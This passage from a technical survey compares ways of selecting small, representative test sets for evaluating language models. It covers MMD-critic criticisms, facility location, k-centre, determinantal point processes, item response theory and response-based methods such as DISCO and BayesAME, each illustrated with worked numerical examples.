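Suppose the evaluator can use only two prototypes, A and B. Each makes up half of the test set, so the witness is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 at A, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at B and +0.1 at C. Its absolute value is largest at B, so the method picks another B input as the criticism, even though B is over-represented and C is missing. Adding that input to the test set would raise the squared MMD from 0.06 to 0.2156.

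The absolute value makes some sense for Kim and colleagues' original purpose. A person who sees one A and one B may conclude that the two are equally common, and so be wrong about B as well as A. But an evaluator needs to treat the two kinds of mismatch differently, because results from a region with too many tests can be given less weight, while a region with none needs new tests. Someone looking for untested regions should therefore keep the sign, rank inputs by witness value from highest to lowest, and stop when the values reach zero. With prototypes A, A and B, this selects only C.

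Descriptions of MMD-critic can obscure this. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes criticisms as coming from parts of the dataset that the prototypes underrepresent, which is true only of the positive ones. The sign convention also varies. In Lloyd and Ghahramani's plots, peaks mark what the model over-represents, whereas with the formula above they mark what the chosen set under-represents. Before using software such as deel-ai's *MMDCritic*, an evaluator should check whether it keeps the sign and which set it subtracts.

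Fekhari and colleagues also rank inputs by the positive witness in kernel herding, so the top-ranked criticism is the input that their method would have added next as a prototype. Herding then recalculates the witness with C in the test set. C now has too large a share, so the next selection goes back to A. A search for criticisms instead keeps comparing the pool with the original prototypes, so it can look for several gaps without restoring the proportions.

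### Rare inputs and outliers

A positive witness marks a region with too few tests, though it may have some. With prototypes A and B, the inputs A and C tie at +0.1, although the evaluator has tested A and not C. This happens because the witness measures how far a kind's share of the test set falls below its share of the pool, and a common kind that is slightly under-represented can fall short by as much as a rare kind with no tests.

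In larger pools, the rare kind of input may not be the top criticism. Suppose the pool has 600 A inputs, 399 B inputs and one C input, and the prototypes are again A, A and B. The witness is −0.067 at A, +0.066 at B and +0.001 at C. The top criticism is now B, which the evaluator has already tested, and C's value is so small that the evaluator could easily overlook it. To find C, the evaluator would have to use only the second half of the formula, the similarity to the chosen set, and ignore how common each input is.

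Lloyd and Ghahramani saw the same effect in Simon Newcomb's set of 66 measurements of the speed of light, which includes two that are far from the rest. A bell curve fitted to all 66 was clearly wrong (the p-value was below 0.001), and the witness function showed that the curve had too little mass in the centre and too much outside it. They then refitted the curve without the two outliers. The p-value rose to about 0.5, so the test found nothing wrong, although the new curve explained the outliers very poorly. They conclude that a test with a Gaussian kernel identifies "dense" discrepancies. An evaluator looking for rare failures may consider this a failing, but Lloyd and Ghahramani do not, because a test sensitive to too many kinds of difference would have little statistical power.

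The witness can also be hard to interpret for text embeddings, which often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, it is the difference between two estimates of how densely inputs lie around a point, and Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that such estimates become very unreliable in high dimensions. In a test with ten-dimensional data, they first reduced the data to two dimensions, and the witness clearly identified the one cluster that the model had fitted badly. Reducing the dimensions of embeddings may make the witness more stable, but it can also merge an unusual input with ordinary ones.

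### What criticisms do to an average score

An evaluator who adds C to the prototypes A, A and B learns that the model fails on it. But the plain average of the four expected scores is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.60, while the true mean is 0.72. Without C the average was 0.80, so adding C changes the estimate from 0.08 too high to 0.12 too low. The squared MMD also rises, from 0.0156 to 0.035, because C makes up a quarter of the test set but only a tenth of the pool.

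Weighting the three kinds by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives each A input a weight of 0.3, brings the estimate back to 0.72. Unlike the quadrature estimate for A, A and B, this estimate would remain correct whatever the model did on C.

In a real pool, the weights have to come from the kernel, so they are only as good as the kernel. An evaluator who does not trust them can report the two groups separately, here as 0.80 on the prototypes and 0 on the criticism. The reader then sees the failure, though 0.80 still overstates the mean. A single unweighted average over both groups is worse than either approach, because it depends on how many criticisms the evaluator happened to add.

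In ProtoDash, Gurumoorthy et al. treat the prototypes with the lowest weights as criticisms, so one procedure finds both. If the method chose one input of each kind in the example, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C would be the criticism. But an input can also receive a low weight because other chosen inputs resemble it, so a low weight does not always indicate a rare kind.

### The pilot study

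In a pilot study, which Jitkrittum's slides reproduce from the paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether criticisms help people. For each question, participants saw example photographs from six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time.

The examples came in four conditions: prototypes with criticisms, prototypes only, a uniform random sample, and a much larger set of unselected images. The first three conditions showed equal numbers of images, so the criticisms took the place of some prototypes. The four participants were all men, and the order of conditions was balanced to offset any learning during the study. Each participant answered 21 questions, including three practice questions at the start.

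| Examples shown | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Uniform random sample | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Participants were most accurate with criticisms, but they took about 20 seconds longer per question than with prototypes alone. One participant said criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group in its prototypes. Participants also said they preferred prototypes with criticisms to the random sample and to the full set of images.

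Four people are too few to establish that criticisms caused the improvement. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the standard error is 10 points for the average with criticisms and about 20 for the average with prototypes only. If we treat the two averages as independent, the 12.5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 23 points. Even the 32.5-point gap between prototypes with criticisms and the random sample is only about one and a half standard errors. Each participant worked under every condition, so comparing each person's results across conditions might give a more precise answer, but this cannot be calculated from the published averages. Kim and colleagues call the study preliminary and say they intend to run a larger one.

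The study tested whether people learn to recognize a group from examples. This might matter to someone who reads through a test set to judge what it contains, but an evaluator needs to know whether a model's results on criticisms reveal more about its behaviour than its results on other inputs, and the study provides no evidence that they do.

### Missing comparisons

The reviews that NIPS published with *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) were mostly favourable, but two of the six reviewers pointed out comparisons missing from the experiments. One wrote that the criticism step looks like outlier selection, yet the paper doesn't compare it with any outlier-selection method. All the baselines select only prototypes, so the reviewer thought they could be seen as "straw-men". In their slides, Kim and colleagues list a human experiment comparing their method with outlier methods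 as future work.

In principle the two approaches differ, because an outlier detector's results do not depend on what the evaluator has already chosen. Suppose the test set contains one A input and C. An outlier detector would still pick C, the oddest input in the pool. The witness is +0.1 at A, +0.3 at B and −0.4 at C, so picking the highest positive value gives B, which makes up three tenths of the pool and has no tests. When the prototypes are all common inputs, as they usually are with a small budget, the two approaches may well pick much the same inputs. The outlier detector would then be simpler, and probably better for finding a single rare input in a large pool.

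Another reviewer, who reported low confidence in the review as a whole, suggested that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The objection is sound. The pilot study did not test this, because people in its random condition saw no prototypes. It needed a condition with prototypes plus a few random images. Evaluators should likewise compare prototypes plus criticisms with prototypes plus random extra inputs. In the example, a random extra input would be C only one time in seven. The witness function selects C every time, but only because the kernel separates C perfectly from the other kinds.

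In *MARGIN*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) later compared their method with MMD-critic on the same USPS handwritten digits. Their method connects each image to its nearest neighbours, gives it a value based on the MMD, and selects as criticisms the images whose values differ sharply from those of their neighbours. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on each method's criticisms alone, using the standard split of 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. They reasoned that criticisms should make poor training data, since many are outliers or borderline cases. MARGIN's criticisms led to significantly more errors than MMD-critic's, which they took as a sign that MARGIN's were better.

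That measure is a doubtful guide for choosing test inputs. A method that picked 50 nearly identical smudged 4s would score very well, because a classifier trained on them would misclassify almost all other digits. MMD-critic's determinant term penalizes this kind of repetition, so its criticisms may have made better training data partly because they were more varied. An evaluator would want that variety. A more relevant test would be whether adding the criticisms to the prototypes reveals failures that the prototypes missed.

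*SAMOSA*, a 2025 paper on choosing which data people should label for training, compares the atypical samples its method selects to criticisms. It suggests that these samples might help people label data more accurately, but its experiments do not test this because they assume that every label is correct.

MMD-critic chooses criticisms using only the distribution of the data, without a model, so they are not necessarily inputs on which a model fails. This is easy to miss, and one of the NIPS reviewers summarized the paper as a way of finding examples on which a model performs badly. The 2021 survey classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method because it analyses only the data distribution. Kim and colleagues left the evaluation of machine-learning models to future work, for which they proposed kernels that depend on the model. Their example is the Fisher kernel, which treats two inputs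 as similar if training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions. With this kernel, a criticism would be an input that the model processes differently from the prototypes, even if its text looks ordinary. Calculating the kernel requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

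## Spreading inputs so that every case has a near neighbour

An evaluator adds criticisms to repair a test set already built to match the pool. An evaluator can also choose inputs from the start so that every input in the pool has a similar one in the test set.

The model's behaviour on C can change the mean score over the pool by at most 0.1, but a failure on a rare kind of input may matter more than its frequency suggests. For example, one message in a thousand to a support chatbot might come from someone in danger. Rare inputs can also become common. If C grew to half of real usage, an evaluator with a result for each kind could reweight the three results, but one who had tested only A and B would need to run new tests.

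### Minimizing the largest distance

The k-centre problem is to choose k inputs that minimise the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest chosen input. This largest distance is called the covering radius. The distances can be computed from the kernel. If every input has similarity 1 to itself, the distance between two feature vectors is √(2 − 2 × similarity). In the example, this distance is 0 between inputs of the same kind and 1.41 between inputs of different kinds.

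The usual greedy method, farthest-first traversal, starts with any input and then repeatedly adds the input farthest from its nearest chosen one. If it starts with an A input, the B inputs and C tie for the second pick, so it takes one kind second and the other third. The covering radius stays at 1.41 until the set contains all three kinds, then falls to 0.

*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) notes that the greedy radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one, provided that the distance is a metric, which requires, among other things, that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Suppose that after k picks some input is at distance r from its nearest chosen input. The k picks and this input are then all at least r apart, because the method always took the farthest input available. For any other set of k inputs, two of these k + 1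 inputs must share a nearest neighbour in that set, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it.

One minus the cosine similarity, a common measure for text embeddings, equals half the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. Farthest-first traversal therefore picks the same inputs with this measure as with Euclidean distance. But because this measure is not a metric, the guarantee weakens from a factor of two to a factor of four.

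A small radius helps an evaluator if scores vary smoothly. If the model's expected score changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expected score on any untested input is within L times the radius of its expected score on the nearest tested input. Sener and Savarese used similar reasoning in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) to choose which examples people should label for training a classifier. Their bound on the gap between the error on the labelled examples and the error on the whole pool depends on the covering radius, so a new label improves the bound only by shrinking the radius. They also assume that the classifier makes no errors on the labelled examples. An evaluator can't assume this about a test set, but the smoothness argument doesn't need it. It does need a reasonably small L, and typos can change a model's answers, which suggests that L can be large.

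### Minimizing the average distance

The covering radius depends on a single input, the worst-served one. Facility location instead adds up how well the test set serves every input in the pool:

facility location score = sum, over all inputs in the pool, of the similarity to the nearest chosen input

The name comes from the problem of deciding where to open depots, when each customer will use the best one available. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to K-medoids clustering, because each input in the pool has one chosen input as its representative. The greedy method adds whichever input raises the score most. In the example, it works as follows:

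| Pick | Gain from adding A | Gain from adding B | Gain from adding C | Choice | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 1 | A | 6 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 1 | B | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 10 |

Facility location and greedy MMD selection make the same first two picks. For the third, MMD selection takes a second A input to bring the selection's proportions closer to the pool's, while facility location takes C because every A input already has a perfect representative.

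As before, the plain average over A, B and C is 0.50, but weighting each chosen input by the number of pool inputs it represents gives the true mean of 0.72. Facility location supplies these weights, which are six for the A input, three for B and one for C. In general, if scores change by at most L per unit of distance, the error of this weighted estimate is at most L times the average distance from each input in the pool to its nearest chosen input. Facility location is therefore a natural objective for estimating an average, and k-centre for limiting the error on any single input.

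Weighting adds some noise, because the result on one A input counts for 60 percent of the estimate. If the evaluator runs each input once, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.19 for the plain average. The matched set of two A inputs and one B input has a standard deviation of 0.22 and also overstates the mean by 0.08, so its typical error is also 0.23. A single run of either set estimates the mean about equally well, but only the set with C shows that the model fails on C.

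Evaluators do not always use these weights. Yao and colleagues use facility location to select 70 to 200 prompts for 35 benchmarks, an average of two to six per benchmark. They take a plain average of the chosen prompts within each benchmark and then average over the benchmarks, so a prompt that represents hundreds of others counts no more than one in the same benchmark that represents a handful.

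Other objectives lie between the worst case and the average. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* describes a 2024 method that groups the pool's inputs by their nearest chosen input, averages the distances to that input within each group and tries to reduce the largest average. A distant input then matters less if its group has many close members.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

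Adding a B input to a test set that contains only A inputs raises the facility location score by 3. Adding it to a set that already contains a B input raises the score by nothing. A function of sets is submodular if it always shows diminishing returns of this kind, so that an input never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. In symbols, for any sets S and T with S inside T, and any input x outside T:

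f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

Facility location is submodular because adding an input to the test set improves coverage of a pool input only by the amount that the similarity between the two exceeds the pool input's best similarity so far. That best similarity never falls as the test set grows, so the improvement from adding a given input cannot grow.

Diminishing returns explain why a greedy method, which never replaces a pick, cannot do very badly. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) give the standard proof in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. Let F be the score of the best possible set of k inputs. At any stage, adding all k of those inputs to the current set would raise its score to at least F. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each input separately sum to at least the gap between the current score and F. At least one of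 them would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy pick closes at least as much.

After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of F. For a budget of three, the gap is at most 30 percent, so the greedy set scores at least 70 percent of the best possible value. As the budget grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast method guarantees a larger fraction for every function of this type. Greedy sets often do much better than the guarantee, and in the example the greedy set reaches the maximum of 10.

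The proof requires that the function start at zero and that adding an input never lower it. Facility location meets both conditions if no similarity is negative, so Yao and colleagues replace negative cosine similarities with zero. The guarantee applies only to the facility location score, so a set that scores 95 percent of the best value may still give a poor estimate of a model's accuracy if the similarities don't predict the model's behaviour well.

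### When everything resembles everything else

In the example, inputs of different kinds have a similarity of 0, but two real prompts in the same language usually have something in common. Suppose the similarity between kinds were 0.6. A single A input would then score 6 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.4 out of a possible 10. Adding a B input would raise the score by 1.2, and adding a C input would raise it by 0.4. The first pick alone would exceed the 63 percent guarantee, so meeting the guarantee would be almost no evidence that the other picks were good.

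Yao and colleagues had this problem, called saturation, in their own pool. When they kept all the similarities, the first few picks captured nearly all of the achievable score, and later gains were several orders of magnitude smaller. Tiny differences in similarity then determine most of the test set, and these may reflect little more than quirks of the embedding. The full similarity table is also large, with about 3.8 billion entries.

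They address this by keeping only the t largest similarities in each row of the table and setting the others to zero. They set t to αn/k, rounded up, where n is the size of the pool, k is the budget and α is a setting. If α is 1, the chosen inputs together keep just enough similarities to cover the pool once, provided that no two of them cover the same input. With that α, n at 61,498 and k at 100, each row would keep 615 entries, which cuts the table to about a hundredth of its size.

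Too small an α makes the choice arbitrary. In the extreme case, each input keeps only its similarity to itself, so each input in the example adds 1 and any three score 3, even three A inputs. Yao and colleagues saw a milder version, in which the candidates' gains were nearly identical because each covered only a handful of others. When α was too large, saturation returned within the first few dozen picks.

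An evaluator therefore has to tune α. Yao and colleagues tuned it by checking how well the selected prompts reproduced the scores of 12 models, which somewhat weakens their claim that the method needs no past results. An evaluator with a new benchmark could reuse a value of α that worked elsewhere, or look for one at which the gains decline steadily, but neither guarantees a good choice.

Lindgren, Wu and Dimakis (2017) proved in *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* that solving the reduced problem, which keeps only the nearest neighbours, gives a nearly optimal answer to the original one. Their proof avoids the strong extra assumptions of earlier ones and gives some theoretical support for using this reduction to save computing time. The result is less useful against saturation, because once scores saturate, many different test sets are nearly optimal, and the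 evaluator is trying to tell those sets apart.

### Determinantal point processes

The determinant of a set's kernel matrix, used earlier to avoid near-duplicates among criticisms, also measures how spread out the set is. It equals the squared volume of the box whose edges are the inputs' feature vectors. Similar inputs have feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which makes the box almost flat.

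A determinantal point process (DPP), in the form most useful for selection, draws each set at random with probability proportional to this determinant. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) traces the idea to physics, where it describes fermions, particles that cannot occupy the same state. In the example, any set with two inputs of the same kind has a determinant of 0, so a DPP limited to three inputs always draws one of each kind. A DPP limited to two inputs includes C one time in three, compared with one in five for a uniform random draw.

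An evaluator who wants a single fixed set can build it greedily, at each step adding the input that gives the largest determinant. Adding an input multiplies the determinant by the variance that a Gaussian process would still assign to that input's score, given the scores on the inputs already chosen. Each step therefore selects the input whose score is hardest to predict from those scores. Dutta and colleagues describe the same rule for placing sensors, where choosing the most uncertain locations also leaves the least uncertainty about the rest.

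The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, but adding an input can lower it, so the 63 percent guarantee doesn't apply. If every input has similarity 1 to itself, the remaining variance is never above 1, so the logarithm starts at 0 and never rises. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix restores the guarantee, because each new input then multiplies the determinant by at least 1.

The determinant and the k-centre objective also differ on mixtures. Suppose that two chosen prompts, one about medicine and one about law, have a cosine similarity of 0, and that a prompt about medical law has a similarity of 0.71 to each. With a cosine kernel, the third prompt's feature vector is a linear combination of the other two, so adding it makes the determinant 0. Its distance from each of them is 0.77, so farthest-first traversal might still pick it. A model that handles both subjects separately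 may fail when they are combined, and in that case the k-centre objective is more useful. A Gaussian kernel reduces this problem because the mixture's feature vector is no longer an exact combination of the other two.

### Rare inputs, copies and distances

The objectives agree in the ten-input example only because no other input competes with C. They disagree in the earlier pool of 600 A inputs, 399 B inputs and one C input if the A inputs form two equal groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.9 between them. After picking one A and one B, facility location gains 300 × 0.1 = 30 from an input in the other A group and only 1 from C, so its third pick leaves C untested. Farthest-first traversal picks C third, because C is 1.41 away from everything and the other A group is only 0.45 away from the A already picked.

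With three inputs, the k-centre set has a covering radius of 0.45, and the average similarity between each input in the pool and its nearest chosen input is 0.97. The facility location set has a radius of 1.41 and an average similarity of 0.999. Facility location ignores C because it optimises only the average, even though the gain is small. An evaluator who wants every rare case to have a near neighbour should check the covering radius of a facility location set, or reserve part of the budget for farthest-first picks.

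| | k-centre | Facility location | Greedy determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single unusual input | Picked early | Counts as one input, so picked late or never | Picked early |
| Extra copies of an input in the pool | Make no difference | Increase its importance | Make no difference |
| Largest distance to a chosen input | At most twice the minimum | No limit | No direct limit |
| Average similarity to the nearest chosen input | Ignored | At least 63 percent of the maximum | Ignored |

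Choosing an exact duplicate of an input already in the test set improves none of the three. Yao and colleagues used facility location to rank whole benchmarks by how much each adds to those ranked before it, using only the text of the prompts, and the ranking postponed near-duplicates. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came first, but MMLU-Pro, a harder test of the same type, came 25th out of 35. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, came 8th, and the previous year's competition came 34th. Postponing the older competition seems sensible. The low rank of MMLU-Pro is more doubtful, since a harder test on subjects already covered may separate models that an easier one cannot.

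Facility location also takes less computation for large pools. It needs only a table of non-negative similarities, most of which can be zero, whereas a DPP needs a positive semidefinite kernel. In Yao and colleagues' comparison on 35 benchmarks, the prompts chosen by facility location reproduced average scores more accurately than those chosen by the k-centre and DPP methods. The ranking might be different if the goal were to find rare failures.

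### Odd and malformed inputs

The main objection to spreading inputs out is that the most distant inputs may be junk. A large pool of prompts is likely to include questions that lost their last line in copying, stray pieces of web code and items with the wrong answer attached. Some of these resemble nothing else in the pool. If the example also contained a garbled input, D, with a similarity of 0 to the other ten, farthest-first traversal could choose A, C and D and leave out B, which makes up more than a quarter of the pool. If 1 percent of the prompts in a pool the size of Yao and colleagues' were garbled, each in its own way, there would be about 615 of them, and a selection of 200 inputs could consist entirely of garbled prompts.

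The closest evidence comes from numerical inputs. Fekhari and colleagues report that farthest-first traversal, which engineers call the coffee-house method, tends to place points near the boundary of the input space, and they describe this as a major problem, especially with many input variables. The version they tested also keeps new points away from the boundary, yet it still chose more boundary points than the methods based on MMD. Their inputs were all valid, so the study shows that spreading favours extreme inputs but does not show that it favours invalid ones. Keeping points away from the boundary does not transfer directly to prompts, because text embeddings have no fixed boundary.

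Weighting limits how much an average score is distorted. D represents only itself, so it would receive a weight of one eleventh, however strangely the model responded to it. In Fekhari and colleagues' tests, weights brought the estimates from spread-out points closer to the reference values. But weighting cannot recover the runs used on junk inputs, and if the set leaves out B, some other input has to represent the B inputs.

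Facility location is less vulnerable to garbled prompts, since an isolated one adds only 1 to the score. But C and D also add only 1 each, so an evaluator who makes the method ignore isolated inputs will lose legitimate rare cases along with the broken ones.

A DPP can include a separate measure of quality. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* describes how to multiply each input's feature vector by a quality score, so that the determinant is larger for sets that are both high-quality and varied. An evaluator could give a low score to prompts that fail a check for missing text or an invalid answer. Alternatively, the evaluator could give higher scores to prompts that were difficult for earlier models. For any of the three objectives, it is simpler to remove faulty prompts from the pool before selection.

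Either approach needs a way to recognize faulty prompts that doesn't rely on their being unusual, since that would exclude C as well. Whether a prompt is faulty also depends on the target distribution. A benchmark question without its last line may have no correct answer, so a model's failure on it means little. But if customers regularly send half-finished messages to a support chatbot, a truncated message is a fair test. Embeddings may place these two kinds of prompt close together, but a person reading through 200 selected prompts could usually tell them apart and replace the faulty ones before running the model.

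## Choosing inputs by how models answer them

A test set chosen from texts alone is only as good as the similarity measure, which may miss a typo that changes a model's answer. Another approach ignores the texts and compares inputs by how earlier models answered them. Suppose exactly the same models pass a chemistry question and a question about contract law. An evaluator who has run one then learns little from the other, however different they look. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISCO* that evaluators should look for variety in models' responses, and that variety among the inputs is not essential.

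### The response matrix

A response matrix has a row for each earlier model and a column for each input. In the small example below, every question has two answer options, so all models that fail a question give the same wrong answer.

| | P | Q | R | S | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 |
| Model 3 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 0.25 |
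| Model 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 |

If P is the chemistry question and Q is the one about contract law, an embedding would place them far apart, and a method that spreads inputs out might well pick both. But their columns are identical, so a method based on responses treats them as redundant.

Results from four models are weak evidence for this. Four models allow only 2⁴ = 16 different columns, so in a pool of 10,000 inputs many would match by chance. Thirty models allow about a billion, so a match is stronger evidence, although questions that every model passes will still have identical columns.

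This approach also requires someone to collect the responses, which was Yao and colleagues' objection to it. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, running 385 earlier models on MMLU takes 3,284 hours on one H100 processor. Their method then saves about 8.5 hours on each new model, so it makes up that time after 389 evaluations. They point out that developers test hundreds of versions of a model during training, and that public leaderboards sometimes offer earlier models' answers to established benchmarks for download.

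### Anchor points and item response theory

Vivek and colleagues proposed anchor points in 2023. Their method groups inputs with similar columns, picks the most central input of each group and weights its result by the group's size. This is close to facility location, with responses in place of embeddings. P and R are one of the best pairs of anchor points in the table. P stands for itself, Q and S, so its weight is 0.75, and R's is 0.25. The estimated scores are 1.00, 0.75, 0 and 0, and only model 3's is wrong.

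Item response theory (IRT) summarizes each column in a few numbers. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an input is:

1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

β is the input's difficulty, and α, its discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a model with ability 1 passes 62 percent of the time and a model with ability 0 passes 38 percent of the time. If β is 4, the chances are 5 and 2 percent, so the input does little to distinguish them. IRT suits the table well because S is the easiest question and R the hardest, and no model passes a harder question while failing an easier one.

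tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, fits an IRT model to the response matrix and picks one input from each group with similar parameters. The evaluator runs a new model on these inputs, estimates its ability from the results and uses the formula to predict its results on all the others. The final estimate is a mixture of this prediction and the weighted average that anchor points would give.

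Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) note in *BayesAME* that estimating IRT parameters reliably takes a large matrix covering hundreds or even thousands of earlier models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) report in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* that fitting these parameters also takes a lot of computation and gives unstable predictions, which make rankings less reliable.

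### Disagreement between models

DISCO gives each input a disagreement score and keeps the inputs with the highest scores. Rubinstein and colleagues try two scores. One, the predictive diversity score, is the sum over answer options of the highest probability that any earlier model gives each option. It is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and 3 if each model puts all its probability on one answer and the models split between three answers, so it is a soft count of different answers.

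The other score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

disagreement = (entropy of the models' average prediction) − (average entropy of each model's prediction)

Disagreement is high when models are individually confident but contradict one another, and zero when they are all unsure in the same way. If the four models in the table are certain of their answers, the second term is zero. In that case, P and Q have a disagreement of 1 bit because they split the models two against two, and R and S have 0.81 bits because they split them three against one.

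A proposition in the paper justifies scoring inputs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If an earlier model is picked at random, the information that its answer to one input gives about its benchmark score equals that input's divergence. The proof assumes that no two models have the same benchmark score, so the score identifies the model. The information that an answer gives about the model's identity is, by definition, the difference between the two entropies, which is the divergence. An evaluator who could run only one input should therefore pick the one on which the models disagree most.

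The proposition doesn't extend to sets, because a second answer adds information only if the first did not already reveal it. Ranking by disagreement picks P and Q, and once the evaluator knows a model's result on P, its result on Q is no news:

| Inputs chosen | Sum of their disagreements | Information from both answers | Models that remain indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 |
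| P and R | 1.81 bits | 1.50 bits | 3 and 4 |
| R and S | 1.62 bits | 1.50 bits | 2 and 3 |

The pair with the largest sum gives the least information. The predictive diversity score doesn't rule out that pair either, because it is 2 for all four inputs and the choice among them is therefore random.

Even for a single input, knowing more about which model gave an answer may be of little use for estimating that model's score. Suppose that models 1 and 4 passed an extra input, T, which does not count towards the benchmark score, and models 2 and 3 failed it. T has 1 bit of disagreement, the same as P. If a model passes P, its score is 1.00 or 0.75, so a guess of 0.875 is off by only 0.125. If a model passes T, its score is 1.00 or 0, and if it fails T, its score is 0.75 or 0.25. The best guess is 0.5 in both cases, the same as before the test.

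### DISCO's results

Rubinstein and colleagues tested DISCO on 424 language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They chose inputs using models published before 13 January 2024 and estimated the scores of the newer ones, about a tenth of the total. To turn answers into a score, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses the probabilities that a model gives to every answer option, so it has more to work with than passes and failures. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the results were as follows:

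| Inputs | Method of estimating the score | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| Anchor points | tinyBenchmarks' mixture | 2.08 | 0.927 |
| Random | Random forest | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| Highest predictive diversity | Random forest | 1.07 | 0.987 |

DISCO's error is 2.38 points lower than the plain average's, but 1.64 points of that reduction come from the random forest, which also works on randomly chosen inputs. Choosing inputs by disagreement accounts for the other 0.74 points and for most of the improvement in ranking. On three other language benchmarks, DISCO's average errors were between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

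Redundancy did not visibly hurt these results. When the researchers took equal numbers of questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, the rank correlation fell slightly, to 0.978. With a budget of 100, the chosen questions may differ enough without balancing, and some repetition helps to average out noise. Balancing subjects also does not directly remove redundancy, because two questions from different subjects can be redundant, as P and Q are.

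The number of earlier models mattered far more. With 100 of them, the rank correlation was 0.969, but with 30 it was 0.844, below the 0.916 from a plain average over random inputs. DISCO also needs a fixed list of answer options with a probability for each, so it currently cannot handle summaries, translations or other free text.

### Relevance, redundancy and regression

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary regression. Each earlier model is a data point, its results on individual questions are the possible predictors, and its full benchmark score is the outcome. Choosing test inputs then means choosing predictors, which statisticians can already do with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). A question's relevance is the mutual information between its results and the full scores, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Its redundancy is its average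 mutual information with the questions already chosen. Jitkrittum found the same two ideas in the squared MMD, but here they are measured on models' responses.

The method first picks the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. In the table, all four models have different scores, so each question's relevance equals its disagreement. After the method picks P, Q has a ratio of 1 / 1 = 1 and R has a ratio of 0.81 / 0.31, or about 2.6. The method therefore picks R next, or S, which has the same ratio. In the researchers' experiments, selecting by relevance alone usually gave worse predictions.

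With real data, they estimate relevance by checking whether models with similar scores got the same result on the question. This also deals with T, which would have almost no relevance because the models that passed it have the highest and lowest scores.

They predict a new model's score with ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum of its results on the chosen questions and penalizes large weights. A version with a quadratic kernel also considers pairs of questions, since passing both may indicate more than the two passes separately. This kernel compares models rather than inputs. For pass-or-fail benchmarks, the quadratic version with mRMR gave the lowest errors and best rankings of the methods they tried when they had 30 or 50 earlier models. It also improved the predictions from anchor points, which agrees with DISCO's evidence that much of the gain comes from how an evaluator turns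 results into a score.

mRMR prefers questions of medium difficulty, whereas anchor points cover the whole range. The broader choice has advantages. With too few earlier models to identify the informative questions, tinyBenchmarks had the lowest errors. Anchor points also did better when the purpose changed. The researchers chose coding problems using the chance of success in one attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. A problem of medium difficulty for one attempt may be easy with 64, and for the larger test sets anchor points were the clear winner.

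### Letting the results decide the size of the test set

In the methods so far, the evaluator has to choose the number of inputs in advance. BayesAME instead keeps adding inputs until its estimate is precise enough. It groups inputs with identical columns and estimates the new model's ability on each group, starting from the earlier models' average score there. A Gaussian kernel compares the columns, so a good result on one group raises the expected result on groups with similar columns. At each step, the method runs the input that would most reduce the uncertainty in the estimated benchmark score.

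The procedure stops when the estimate has moved by less than a set threshold over a recent run of inputs and the 95 percent interval around the score is narrower than a second threshold. If the evaluator sets the second threshold to 0.02, the interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score. The interval is only as trustworthy as the assumption that inputs with similar columns will get similar results from the new model.

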